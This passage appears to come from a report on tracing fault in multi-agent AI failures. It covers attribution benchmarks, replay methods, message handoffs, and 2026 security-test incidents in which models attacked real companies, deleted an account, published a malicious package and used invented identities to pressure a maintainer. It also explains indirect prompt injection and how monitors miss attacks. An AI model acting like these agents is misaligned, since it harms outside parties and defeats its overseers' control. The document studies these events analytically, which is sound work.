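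The scores in the table can't be ranked against each other because the tests differ. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues chose SOAP's settings using labelled runs from the same test sets, then tested it on half of each set. That left only 29 Magentic-One runs from Who&When, so each run counts for over three points of the score. ReCast had a harder test because it was trained on separate data.

ReCast also scored 91.4% on Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, but only after Jin and colleagues had trained it on part of that set. Who&When Pro is also easier than the original. A random guess is right about a quarter of the time, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 63.6% with no training on it. A company whose failures closely resemble a large collection of labelled ones might hope for similar accuracy, but an unusual incident is more like those in the original Who&When. Every method in the table picks the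 wrong step more often than the right one on both Who&When and TraceElephant. The methods can therefore suggest where an investigator should look first, but they are much too unreliable to settle who caused a loss.

### Changing one step and running it again

All of these scores measure agreement with human labels. Replay methods test a suspected step directly. They return the system to its state just before that step, change the agent's action, let the run continue, and compare the outcomes.

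Shah describes a customer-support agent that receives a message containing a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call moved the money, but the agent had decided on the refund a step earlier. To find that step, Shah's software keeps everything before a given step fixed, has the same model choose again many times, and counts how often the refund still happens.

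Redoing the choice at an early step also redoes every later choice, so even an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which a new choice still makes a statistically clear difference to the outcome. After that step, the outcome is settled. The method found the right step in artificial runs where Shah had planted the cause, which confirms that the calculation works. However, the demonstrations used simulated tools, so they are not yet evidence that the method finds causes in real incidents.

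Bonagiri and colleagues' method, CausalFlow, replaces actions instead of redrawing them. A model proposes three small corrections to each step, and the step counts as responsible if at least one correction makes the run succeed. Across four test sets, these corrections repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%.

That figure probably overstates how often one step was to blame. On the two sets that involved web browsing, a model predicted whether the corrected run would have succeeded, and nobody reran it. The model that wrote the corrections had also seen the right answer to the task, and on one browsing set the result fell by 21 percentage points when the answer was withheld. If a correction gives away the answer, its success is weak evidence that the original step was at fault. CausalFlow also doesn't control for luck, and an agent that fails once may well succeed on a second attempt without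 any correction.

Canale and Soulis add that control. In their simulated online shop, agents handle refunds, product recalls and stock records. After an agent fails, another model sees the full trace and proposes one replacement action at one step. The software reruns the rest of the task five times with the replacement and five times with the agent's original action. The score, which they call causal repair, is

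success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action.

The second term makes a large difference, because 27.7% of the reruns succeeded even when the original action was repeated at a randomly chosen step.

One case shows how the scoring works. An agent took 44 steps to handle a claim for late deliveries but did not send the customer a complete email. Seven models proposed a different email at step 43. All five reruns with the new email succeeded, compared with one in five with the original, so the change scored +80 percentage points. Two other models changed step 34 so that the agent looked up an order. Three of five reruns then succeeded, compared with none without the change, for a score of +60. Another model changed the amount of a refund at step 42 and scored −60, because no reruns succeeded with the new amount, compared with three of five with the original.

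Two repairs work in this case, nine steps apart, so replay has not identified a single cause. Canale and Soulis acknowledge this limit. If an agent doesn't read the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40, correcting either step can make the run succeed, although the problem began at step 5. Replay can show where someone could have prevented the failure, but not whether anyone had a duty to prevent it.

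Thirteen models were tested on 62 failures. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at +51.3 points, with a 95% interval from +40 to +63. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and five of the failures were not repaired by any model. Replay does at least prevent a model from scoring just as well by always naming the last step. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it could choose the step and +28.1 when it had to choose the last one.

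### What replay needs, and where it breaks

Replay requires an environment that investigators can restore. In Canale and Soulis's simulation, the software checks that every earlier observation is identical before it changes anything. A bank will not restore its systems to an earlier state so that a firm can test its payment agent, and Shah excludes tools with real side effects. A firm that wants to replay incidents would have to build a copy of its environment beforehand and save the agent's state as it works. The original model must also still be available, but providers change their hosted models over time. Even an unchanged model can respond differently to identical input.

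Because of that variation, every comparison needs repeated runs. Five reruns give only a rough estimate, since a single success changes the success rate by 20 percentage points, and more reruns cost more money. Canale and Soulis used small models as their agents because leading models would have needed ten to a hundred times as much computing power.

They also kept only failures that recurred in at least two of three fresh attempts at a task. This makes sense for a test set, but it leaves out accidents that happen once. If the payment agent would catch the forged invoice in nineteen runs out of twenty, most reruns will succeed whatever the investigator changes. The investigator may then be able to conclude only that the agent had a 5% failure rate and that someone chose to accept it.

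A fault is harder to trace when a run contains several errors. If two mistakes are each enough to make the run fail, correcting only one does not prevent the failure, so neither counts as decisive, just as neither clerk was responsible under the but-for test when either approval was enough. If the run fails only when both mistakes occur, correcting either one prevents the failure, so each appears fully responsible. Shah handles this second case by using the Shapley value, a formula for sharing out a joint result, to divide the credit between the steps.

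Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, drop the requirement that correcting a single step must make the run succeed. They count a step as contributing to the failure if it was wrong given what had happened so far, was never corrected later, and contributed to the outcome. They argue that complex failures often have several causes, and that people labelling a log can't obtain a perfect replacement action or see what would have followed from it. Both points are sound, but under their definition the labeller must still judge whether a step contributed, and the counterfactual test was supposed to replace that judgement.

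The choice of definition may affect which methods appear to work. Yeh and colleagues report that their own method, OAT, finds sets of faulty steps better than leading models do. When Jin and colleagues tested OAT on identifying the single earliest mistake, it scored 9.7% on the assembled teams in Who&When, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored 32.0%.

Experts disagree about the labels even when they share a definition. Before discussion, agreement among the people who labelled TraceElephant was 0.72 on which component was at fault and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Some of a judge's apparent errors may therefore be defensible readings of the log.

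Hindsight is another reason for caution, especially under a rule that faults a checking agent for missing an error. Canale and Soulis also had four of their models watch the same 62 failing runs as they unfolded, with one chance to replace an action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from +45.2 points after the event to +30.6 live. The other three models showed no clear difference, so the drop may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol. It still suggests that an error that is obvious in the finished trace may not have been obvious to the agent whose job was to catch it.

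### Whether an agent can answer for its acts

An agent that causes a failure is not necessarily blameworthy or liable for it. Some people, including Burgess, think that agents could eventually bear responsibility themselves. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" that would have to make good any damage they caused. But by 2020 the Parliament had declared that AI systems have no legal personality.

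A more modest proposal is to make agents accountable in the sense that others can check what they did. The separate identities and logs of tool calls that IMDA recommends would help people find out which agent acted and on whose authority, without requiring anyone to treat the agent as a person.

Porter and colleagues, like Chan and colleagues, hold the opposing view that accountability stays with humans. Porter and colleagues assume that AI systems cannot choose otherwise, but the view does not depend on this assumption. The fact that answering for an outcome usually means explaining it, paying compensation or suffering a penalty is enough to support it.

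An agent can explain its conduct when asked, but the explanation may be unreliable, so logs and reruns are better evidence. When Canale and Soulis had GPT-6 Luna diagnose the same 62 failures twice, it chose the same step only 74% of the time. The model was diagnosing recorded runs, not explaining its own motives, but there is little reason to expect its accounts of its own conduct to be more consistent.

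Penalties are harder still to apply. Since the model does not learn in use, a reprimand changes the agent only if the harness stores it. It is also unclear what a court would be punishing, since thousands of agents may share one model, and a developer can replace the model, the prompt or the memory and keep the agent's name. The burden of shutting the agent down would fall on the developer and the firm. If the purpose is to make them more careful, it is simpler to penalise them directly.

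Limited personhood is most plausible as a way of paying victims, because an injured party could claim against the agent even when nobody is at fault. But an agent owns only what someone gives it. If the law made the payment agent a person and required its developer to provide it with 10,000 dollars, the firm could recover at most a quarter of the 40,000 dollars paid to the forger, and the developer might not be liable for the rest. The law could prevent this by also allowing claims against the developer, but personhood would then add little to what compulsory insurance could do without it.

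## Messages between agents

The reader agent accurately copied the supplier's name, the amount and the account number from the forged invoice into its note to the payment agent, but left out that the firm had never paid into that account before. Both agents may have done what their developer intended, so a search for the agent that made the decisive mistake could find nothing. The fault may lie in the message, in the format the two agents used, or in the decision to let one agent act on another's notes.

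### From sender to receiver

An investigator can examine a message's content, its omissions, the authority it carries and the checks the receiver makes. The reader agent's note was accurate, but it omitted that the account was new and that the account number came from the invoice, not from the firm's own supplier records. The firm had asked the reader agent only to copy details, but the payment agent treated every note from it as a request to pay, which gave the note more authority than its sender had. The payment agent could check that the account number had the right number of digits and that the amount was within its limit, but the forger's details would pass both checks.

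This note was a direct message, which one agent addresses to another and software can easily log. Agents also communicate through shared records, such as files and databases, whose writers may not know who will read them or when. *MarkovSim* (2026) describes a system that runs computer simulations and whose agents hand over work only through documents with a fixed layout. One agent turns a problem specification into a plan, and a human engineer approves both documents. Another agent then carries out the plan without seeing the specification, so the engineer's approval is the last chance to notice that the plan omits a requirement.

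Agents can also communicate through anything that one can write and another can read, including file names and error logs, even if nobody designed it as a channel. During the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, agents that were supposed to be isolated used a message board that nobody had approved. Since such a channel has no designer who can be asked why it lacked a check, the questions go to whoever gave the agents access to the same storage and whoever was supposed to be watching it.

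### How often messages fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 ways in which teams of agents fail. Six of them concern dealings between agents, and these made up about 32% of the failures in 1,642 traces. The most common of the six was an agent acting against its own stated reasoning, at about 13% of all failures. Drifting away from the task and failing to ask for clarification each made up about 7%, restarting the conversation and ignoring another agent's input about 2% each, and withholding information less than 1%.

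The last figure probably misses most omissions like the one in the invoice case, which makes them look rarer than they are. Someone reading a trace can count a fact as withheld only if the trace shows that the sender had it. If the reader agent never had access to the supplier's old account number, it withheld nothing, and the closest category would be the payment agent's failure to ask. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the categories are more useful now than the percentages.

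In the largest category, an agent contradicts its own reasoning. This can happen with no other agent present, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) connects it to messages because other agents may already have acted on the reasoning the agent stated.

### A missing fact

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, tampered with messages in transit and observed how the agents responded. Teams of agents attempted 100 tasks, including administering a website and repairing software. In over 29,000 runs, the researchers blocked some messages and delayed, altered or shortened others. About 80% of the runs with a fault ended in failure.

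Among the failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. The figure was 76.2% when the software removed part of a message but left the rest readable, and zero when it blocked the final handoff completely. An agent can carry on with an incomplete message, as the payment agent did, but it has to stop or time out if the message it is waiting for never arrives.

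These figures include some runs in which the agents got the right answer. In one, the checking agent accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The run counted as a failure because the task required the evidence as well as the correct answer.

Facts can also be lost before the sender writes anything. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested chains of agents that had to work out hidden rules, with each agent leaving a note of up to 300 characters for the next. Most of the loss came from agents basing each note on the previous one. When agents wrote from the full record under the same length limit, the two strongest models regained 70% and 82% of what the chain had lost. The explanation, given in the title, is that agents leave out observations they don't yet know will matter. The reader agent might likewise have had no reason to think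 an account's history was important.

A complete message may still fail if the receiver does not use it. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) separates this problem from missing information by giving the receiver all the information directly. An investigator could test the payment agent the same way, by giving it a note that marks the account as new. If it still pays the forger, the omission made no difference and the fault lay with the receiver.

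### A guess passed on as fact

Suppose a poor scan had left one digit of the account number unclear, and the reader agent had chosen a 7 over a 1. The payment agent would have received a complete account number with no sign of the doubt. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this confidence laundering in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*. A request to a tool has to contain one number, so it looks the same whether the agent is certain or nearly guessing. Sending a signal of the sender's uncertainty with its output made the receiver less overconfident in every model they tested.

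Shi and colleagues would also pass on some of the numbers the sender's model computes internally, because a single confidence score does not show why the model was unsure. This seems impractical between companies, since the receiving model would have to be compatible and people could not interpret these numbers in a dispute. A short written warning that the sixth digit may be a 1 would be enough for the clerk. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a similar practice in existing systems, where agents debate and each reports its confidence and remaining doubts before the final judgement.

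Even with a perfect scan, the reader agent had evidence only that the invoice listed a certain account. In its note, the agent made the stronger claim that the account was the supplier's.

### An instruction that gains authority

An agent may also treat a message as permission that nobody gave. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,296 trials of workplace tasks such as sending a document to an outside company. In each trial, a reviewing agent correctly found a reason to stop, such as a missing security approval. A second step turned this finding into a handoff message. Another agent then read the handoff, but not the full policy, and chose an action.

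The acting agent never took a forbidden action when the handoff passed the finding on unchanged, but it did so in 60.8% of trials when the handoff left the problem for someone else to resolve later. In one example, the handoff still mentioned the approval but called it a formality, and the agent asked to send the document. Other handoffs treated an expired exception as a precedent. These rates do not measure how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately produced the distortions and the acting agent was instructed not to treat caveats as a reason to stop.

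Sun and colleagues took 64 handoffs that had led to forbidden actions in 85.2% of trials and restored four items: an order to stop, the unmet condition, the person who could resolve it and a safe alternative. Forbidden actions fell to zero. In a related test, adding only the order to stop also eliminated them, but adding only the unmet condition left the rate at 73.4%. A note marking the account as "new" might therefore not have stopped the payment agent, but the instruction "do not pay until someone has telephoned the supplier" probably would have.

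The researchers also left the 64 handoffs unchanged and told the acting agent to check its authorisation. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%. Either the sending agent or the acting agent could therefore have prevented nearly all of them.

### Agents that reinforce each other's error

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied 3,211 debates in which a group of agents discussed a question over several rounds and got it wrong. Many of the failures began in the second round, when the agents first saw each other's answers. Agents agreed too early, and minorities with the correct answer gave in to the majority.

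In a sample of 500 successful debates, 91.2% also contained at least one error, so errors alone did not distinguish them from the failed ones. The failed debates differed in what happened after the errors. Agents agreed prematurely in 71% of failed debates, compared with 20% of successful ones, and kept a wrong view of the problem in 60%, compared with 8%. The second comparison is partly circular, because a group that keeps a wrong view will usually give a wrong answer.

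Groups of seven agents failed about as often as groups of three and were more likely to suppress a correct minority. Letting agents look up evidence reduced the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that required combining facts from several documents. If the firm had asked five more agents to vote on the forged invoice, all of them would probably have approved it, because nothing in the invoice showed that it was forged. One agent with access to past payments would have been much more likely to notice the new account.

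### Communication patterns

Zhou and colleagues compared three ways of connecting the same kinds of agents. In the sequential pattern, the agents passed work along a single chain. In the hierarchical pattern, a supervisor delegated the work and checked the result. The pattern they call flat added a direct route to the chain, which carried a copy of the worker's evidence to the agent making the final decision. The table shows the percentage of website-administration runs using the model DeepSeek V4 Flash that still succeeded when one message went missing.

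| Pattern | Request to act lost | Result of an action lost | Final evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 90.7 | 72.2 | 0.0 |
| Hierarchical | 94.6 | 62.5 | 0.0 |
| Flat | 87.0 | 75.9 | 94.4 |

In these tasks, the worker looked things up repeatedly, so it could often recover a lost result by looking it up again. The worker had finished by the final handoff, and only the flat pattern had a second copy. In three of the other four groups of tasks, the worker did not look things up again, and losing a request or a result made every run fail.

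Across all the faults, 53.0% of runs succeeded in the flat pattern, compared with about 3% in each of the others. That gap overstates the flat pattern's advantage, because five of the six faults in the main experiment struck the final handoff, which the extra route bypassed. The extra route also helps only if the fault does not reach it. If an invoice is forged, a second copy of it is forged too, so the payment agent needed an independent source, such as the firm's supplier records.

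Switching to the flat pattern also rescued many more failed runs (between 19.3% and 27.0%) than switching models did (between 0.2% and 4.5%). In this experiment, at least, whoever connected the agents had far more influence over the outcome than whoever supplied the model.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) models the spread of an error between agents like an infection. While few agents have adopted the error, the model is approximately

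s(t+1) = ((1 − δ)I + βA) s(t),

where s(t) lists how far each agent has adopted the error at step t, A records which agents read which others, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves s(t) unchanged. β is the rate at which agents adopt the error from one another, and δ is the rate at which they drop it. It follows that the error grows if β multiplied by ρ(A) is greater than δ, where ρ(A), the largest eigenvalue of A, measures how densely the agents are connected. For five agents that all read one another, ρ(A) is 4. For five agents in a ring, each reading only one neighbour, it is 1. If β is 0.1 and δ is 0.2, the error spreads in the first group and dies out in the second. In the experiments, errors spread quickly when agents were highly connected or communicated through a central hub.

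An error that starts with one agent may do little damage. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six communication patterns on questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when every agent received a false fact, but by only about 2 to 4 points when one agent did. The communication pattern mattered most when every agent received the false fact. With the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, accuracy then fell from 38% to 8% when all the agents read one another, but only from 34% to 28% when they revised their work in rounds of feedback. These starting scores are low, so stronger models may behave differently.

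Passing work along a chain can even remove errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains in which each agent rewrote an answer after seeing the original question and all the earlier answers. In chains of three, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272 between the first agent and the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, perhaps because later agents removed some true claims along with the false ones. Unlike these agents, the payment agent saw only the reader agent's note, so it had much less chance of correcting errors.

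### Who answers for a bad message

Suppose a different company had made each agent and the firm had connected them. The loss would not have occurred if the reader agent had marked the account as new, the payment agent had looked up past payments, or the firm had required a check on new accounts. Both companies and the firm are therefore causally responsible. Their role responsibility depends on which duties each had taken on.

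The case against the maker of the sending agent is weak, because the agent did the copying it was sold to do. It would be stronger if the maker had promised that the agent would flag changed accounts and the firm had given the agent the supplier records needed to do so.

The case against the receiver's maker is stronger. Burgess's rule that the receiver is responsible for what it accepts points to this company, and Sun and colleagues' experiment shows that a receiver can often protect itself from a bad handoff. A company that sells an agent for making payments should expect forged account details and build in a check against past payments. But if the firm refused the agent access to those payments, the maker could only have had the agent decline to pay or warn the firm.

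The case for holding the firm responsible is the strongest, because it designed the channel. It decided that a note from a copying agent was enough to start a payment, and only the firm could have known what both agents were able to check. It could have required each note to include the date of the last payment to the account, so that an empty field would show the omission. A small firm that buys ready-made agents may not realise that it is designing anything, which is a good reason to expect the makers to say plainly what their agents do not check. In the original case, the developer also designed the note, so it shares this responsibility.

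A required field would also make later disputes easier to settle. The sender's maker would be responsible if the sender left it empty or filled it in wrongly, and the receiver's maker if the receiver ignored it. But Cemri, Pan and colleagues warn that standard message formats alone do not fix failures between agents, and Shi and colleagues point out that a neatly structured field can look as if someone has already validated it.

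Legal responsibility is less settled, especially when an agent chooses another company's agent during a run. Srinivasan, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* in 2026, argues that product liability assumes someone selected a product's components in advance, which is not true in such cases. Her suggestions include making the companies jointly liable, dividing liability in proportion to fault, and presuming that the developer of the agent that delegated the work is mainly responsible. With that presumption, an injured party could sue without first tracing the whole chain of agents. It would not help in the invoice case, where the firm paired the agents itself.

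### Records that make a handoff traceable

Zhou and colleagues could identify a damaged message because their software recorded both what the sender produced and what the receiver got. Their description of a message includes its identifier, sender, receiver, task, session, round, content, format, version and time. But Srinivasan says that exchanges between agents typically go unlogged, and she wants regulators to require a record of every handoff, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it.

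An agent identifier connects the record of a message to a party, and it should name the developer and the exact version of the model and harness. Without a reliable identifier, even a complete log can't show whose agent sent the message.

A signed delegation records what an agent had permission to do. The party granting the permission attaches a digital signature, a code that others can verify and that no longer matches if anyone alters the document. The firm could sign a delegation allowing the payment agent to pay up to 50,000 dollars to accounts already on file until the end of the year. The delegation would not cover the forger's account, and an old approval could not authorise payments after the expiry date. But a signature does not make the facts in a message true. If someone had already added the forger's account to the file, the delegation would have covered the payment.

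Comparing the agents' logs shows where a warning disappeared. If the reader agent's log contains a warning about the new account but the payment agent's log does not, the channel dropped it. If both logs contain the warning, the payment agent did not act on it. If neither does, the reader agent never sent one, and the remaining question is whether anyone had required it to.

Either owner could appear blameless if only its own agent's log were checked. The reader agent's log would show that it copied the invoice correctly, and the payment agent's log would show that it received a valid request and obtained the clerk's approval. Both logs would be accurate, but neither would show why nobody compared the account with the old one. A 2026 opinion piece in the online magazine Observer describes the same problem in an imagined chain of medical agents, in which one helps with a diagnosis, another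 writes the prescription and a third dispenses the wrong drug. Each company has a record of only its own agent's work, so no company has a record of what passed between the agents.

Current protocols supply some of these records. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, an agent publishes a description of itself that can name the organisation behind it, and each message has an identifier that helps to match the two sides' logs. The Model Context Protocol similarly matches each request to its response. Neither protocol requires the sender to state where a fact came from, how certain it is, or who authorised a request, although developers can add such fields. Neither requires companies to keep their logs or show them to an injured party. OpenTelemetry, a project that sets common formats for monitoring software, has published conventions for recording agents' actions and tool calls, but Srinivasan notes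 that no law requires anyone to use them.

Companies also have a reason not to keep matching logs, since a record that traces a fault can be used against them. The Observer piece therefore predicts that pressure to keep such logs will come from the businesses that buy agents, much as insurers and buyers brought about maintenance records in aviation. The firm in the invoice case would have had the most leverage before signing its contracts, when it could have made access to both companies' logs a condition of the purchase.

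## The software and physical environment

Complete logs from both agents would show what they told each other, but the 40,000 dollars moved only when the bank's software carried out a request. In a run, the environment supplies what the agents observe, such as invoices and supplier records, and turns their actions into consequences. Zhu and Cai add that it determines which actions are possible. These functions concern causal responsibility. Role responsibility also applies because somebody owns each piece of software and decides what it returns and who may use it.

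### One tool call from start to finish

A tool call begins when the model writes a request and ends when the harness shows the model the result. The table traces the call that paid the forger.

| Step | In the invoice case | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The payment agent's model writes a request to transfer 40,000 dollars | Model company: the model. Developer: the prompt and the list of tools |
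| Check in the harness | The harness holds the request until the clerk approves it | Developer: which checks exist. Firm: their settings. Clerk: the approval |
| Check in the tool | The bank's software confirms the firm's login and payment limit | Bank: the software. Firm: the login and the limit it chose |
| Effect | The money leaves the firm's account | Bank |
| Returned result | The bank's software reports a completed transfer, and the harness passes this to the model | Bank: what the report contains. Developer: how much of it the model sees |

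The call passes two permission checks. The second cannot replace the first because it is done by the bank's software, which can't check whether the firm owes anybody 40,000 dollars. The harness or the clerk had to compare the payment with the firm's supplier records earlier.

In the automatic mode of Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, a classifier checks each proposed action before it takes effect, unless a rule already allows it. If the action matches a blocking rule, the harness refuses it and sends the agent the reason. The agent can then try something else, but after three refusals in a row the harness prompts the user.

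The information a check is given strongly affects what it catches. Anthropic tested another monitor, which reviews runs afterwards, on a run in which its model Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while calling them simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not. Hiding the reasoning would not work in every case, though. The monitor caught a second model's attack mainly because that model had described the harm in its reasoning.

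### What the agents observe

A tool can return a result that is false or outdated. If the firm updates its supplier records every night and a supplier closes its account at nine in the morning, an agent that looks up the account at noon gets the old number. Burgess would have the agent reject false results, but an outdated number looks the same as a current one unless the tool also returns the date of the last update, which is up to whoever runs the records.

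Data can also contain instructions. A language model receives both as text, so an attacker could hide a sentence in an invoice that instructs the reader agent to describe the account as verified. Engineers call this indirect prompt injection. SecurityWeek reports that security companies regularly demonstrate it against products such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, and that Google confirmed and fixed one such flaw reported by the company Noma. The attacker is clearly to blame, but the method is well known, so a developer whose agent reads documents from strangers should expect it, and so should a firm that lets such an agent start payments.

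### Permissions and effects that cannot be undone

Permissions limit how much damage a bad observation can do. An agent allowed to pay only accounts already on file can't pay the forged invoice. If the firm instead gave the agent the finance director's login to save time, the same invoice could lead it to empty the account. Zhu and Cai point out that authority is separate from ability, so a weak model can hold broad credentials. They also prefer tools that accept only named operations with fixed fields, because the service can check and record each request. Checking and recording are harder when an agent uses the same service through a screen, with a mouse and keyboard.

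Whether an action can be undone depends on the environment as much as on the action. Deleting a customer's record is harmless in a test copy, a nuisance in a database with backups, and permanent in one without them. The bank might recall the firm's payment if someone noticed within the hour, but not once the forger had withdrawn the money. The harder an effect is to reverse, the stronger the case for checking before the action instead of afterwards. The deployer and the owner of the tool should decide when to check first, and could, for example, delay every first payment to a new account by a day. They should not leave that decision to the agent. In one incident described below, a model justified taking over somebody's cloud infrastructure partly by claiming it was harmless and reversible.

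Physical action makes both of the environment's roles less dependable. A database returns an exact record, while a camera gives only a partial view, and a motor may not move exactly as instructed. Zhu and Cai also mention wear, and consequences that nobody can undo. In the collision at sea that Porter and colleagues describe, salt on the cameras means the investigation has to include whoever was supposed to maintain them, a party with no equivalent in the invoice case.

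Most of the evidence about agents that operate robots and laboratory equipment comes from controlled settings. Zhu and Cai conclude that this evidence shows the agents can do the work within limits, but does not show that they are reliable when unattended in the open world. They suggest that a laboratory agent restricted to approved procedures, with interlocks that block unsafe actions, may deserve more trust than an agent that seems less consequential but has unrestricted access to networks and credentials.

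### Tests that reached real companies

An agent may also mistake a live system for a simulated one. In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had entered real companies' systems during security tests. All three had used the contractor Irregular, which builds simulated networks for models to attack. In a typical test, called a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must break into a machine and retrieve hidden information, the flag.

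Anthropic reported four incidents in which it had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The prompts did not limit where the models could look for the flag, and Anthropic had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag, came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and attacked it in all four runs of the test. It reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, and in one run it deleted a user's account.
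- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen outside systems ran it. One of them leaked login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but this could not undo what had already happened on those systems.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.
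- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to give up. The command for doing so failed because of another configuration error, this time in Anthropic's harness. The model tried to stop eight times in all, but it also broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information.

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and called the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (their tendency to behave as their developer intends). It also promised repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". In September, after a longer investigation that also uncovered the January incident with Opus 4.6, Anthropic still called the configuration error the proximate cause, but it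 now also found that the models had failed by reasoning in a biased way and acting recklessly.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* concentrates on the company whose name matched the fictional one. Irregular says that it left internet access on unintentionally and overlooked the real domain when it chose the fictional name. It also says that the instructions gave the target's internal addresses and that the models went outside "despite receiving no such instructions". This is compatible with Anthropic's statement that the prompts set no limits, since giving a model the target's address does not forbid it to go elsewhere.

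Irregular also argues that the incident shows nothing notable about any model's capabilities or behaviour, because the real site was poorly protected and most leading models could have broken into it. This is a good argument about capabilities, but it does not explain why a model attacked the site.

Meta's case is much less well documented. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites unnamed sources who said the model Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a weakness in an outside service. Meta blamed Irregular for a misconfiguration that gave the model internet access. Irregular replied that this was the same fault Anthropic had already disclosed, and that the model had not escaped from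 a secured environment.

Google's incidents happened in May, but Google confirmed them only in September. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Gemini guessed a password in one run and, in two others, used login details that other people had left public. Google said Gemini mistook the sites for part of the test, stopped once it determined that they belonged to real companies, and caused no damage. Google did not consider this misalignment. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* reports that Google blamed a bug in the test environment, and that Irregular again said the problem was the one already reported.

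### The UK AISI runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, had a similar incident in July 2026, though no outside contractor was involved. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters. It ran one security challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

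Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in their 44 runs. These rates are a poor basis for comparing models because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the challenge, and later agents found and used them.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and AISI contained the incident within about an hour. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm in the outside world.

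AISI partly blamed its own design. Some prompts wrongly led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the permitted scope. The instructions did not prohibit deceiving people, and AISI did not monitor the runs in real time. AISI also admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. But it held that the faulty prompts did not fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes acted the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended. Anthropic, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), described its model's actions as unauthorised, noted that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and promised an analysis.

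### Whether the environment was at fault

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* summarises the defence: "The environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it." But the false statement was in the prompt, which came from Anthropic, so some of the fault belongs to the harness. The defence would still hold if the models had good reason to believe what they were told.

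The missing barrier was a cause. Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated. The agents' choices also pass the but-for test, since an open connection harms nobody until an agent uses it to attack someone. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. It does not say how many of those simulations had an open connection, but it says the vast majority of runs of the test with the matching name stayed inside the simulation.

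Anthropic's replay experiments suggest that Mythos 5 was not simply deceived. Researchers showed each tool result from the run separately to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly identified such signs in only about 1% of its actions. It even took the correct date, in 2026, as proof that the environment was staged.

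The researchers then went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and strengthened the evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test in about 45% of them, much as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was live and not a replica stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of replays.

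Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. It acted against the company in about 69% of unaltered replays and in 67% when the researchers added a record showing that the company had existed for years. The rate fell to 23% with a notice on the site that access was not permitted, and to zero with a note from the operator prohibiting access. Anthropic might therefore have prevented the attack by adding a sentence prohibiting access to the original prompt.

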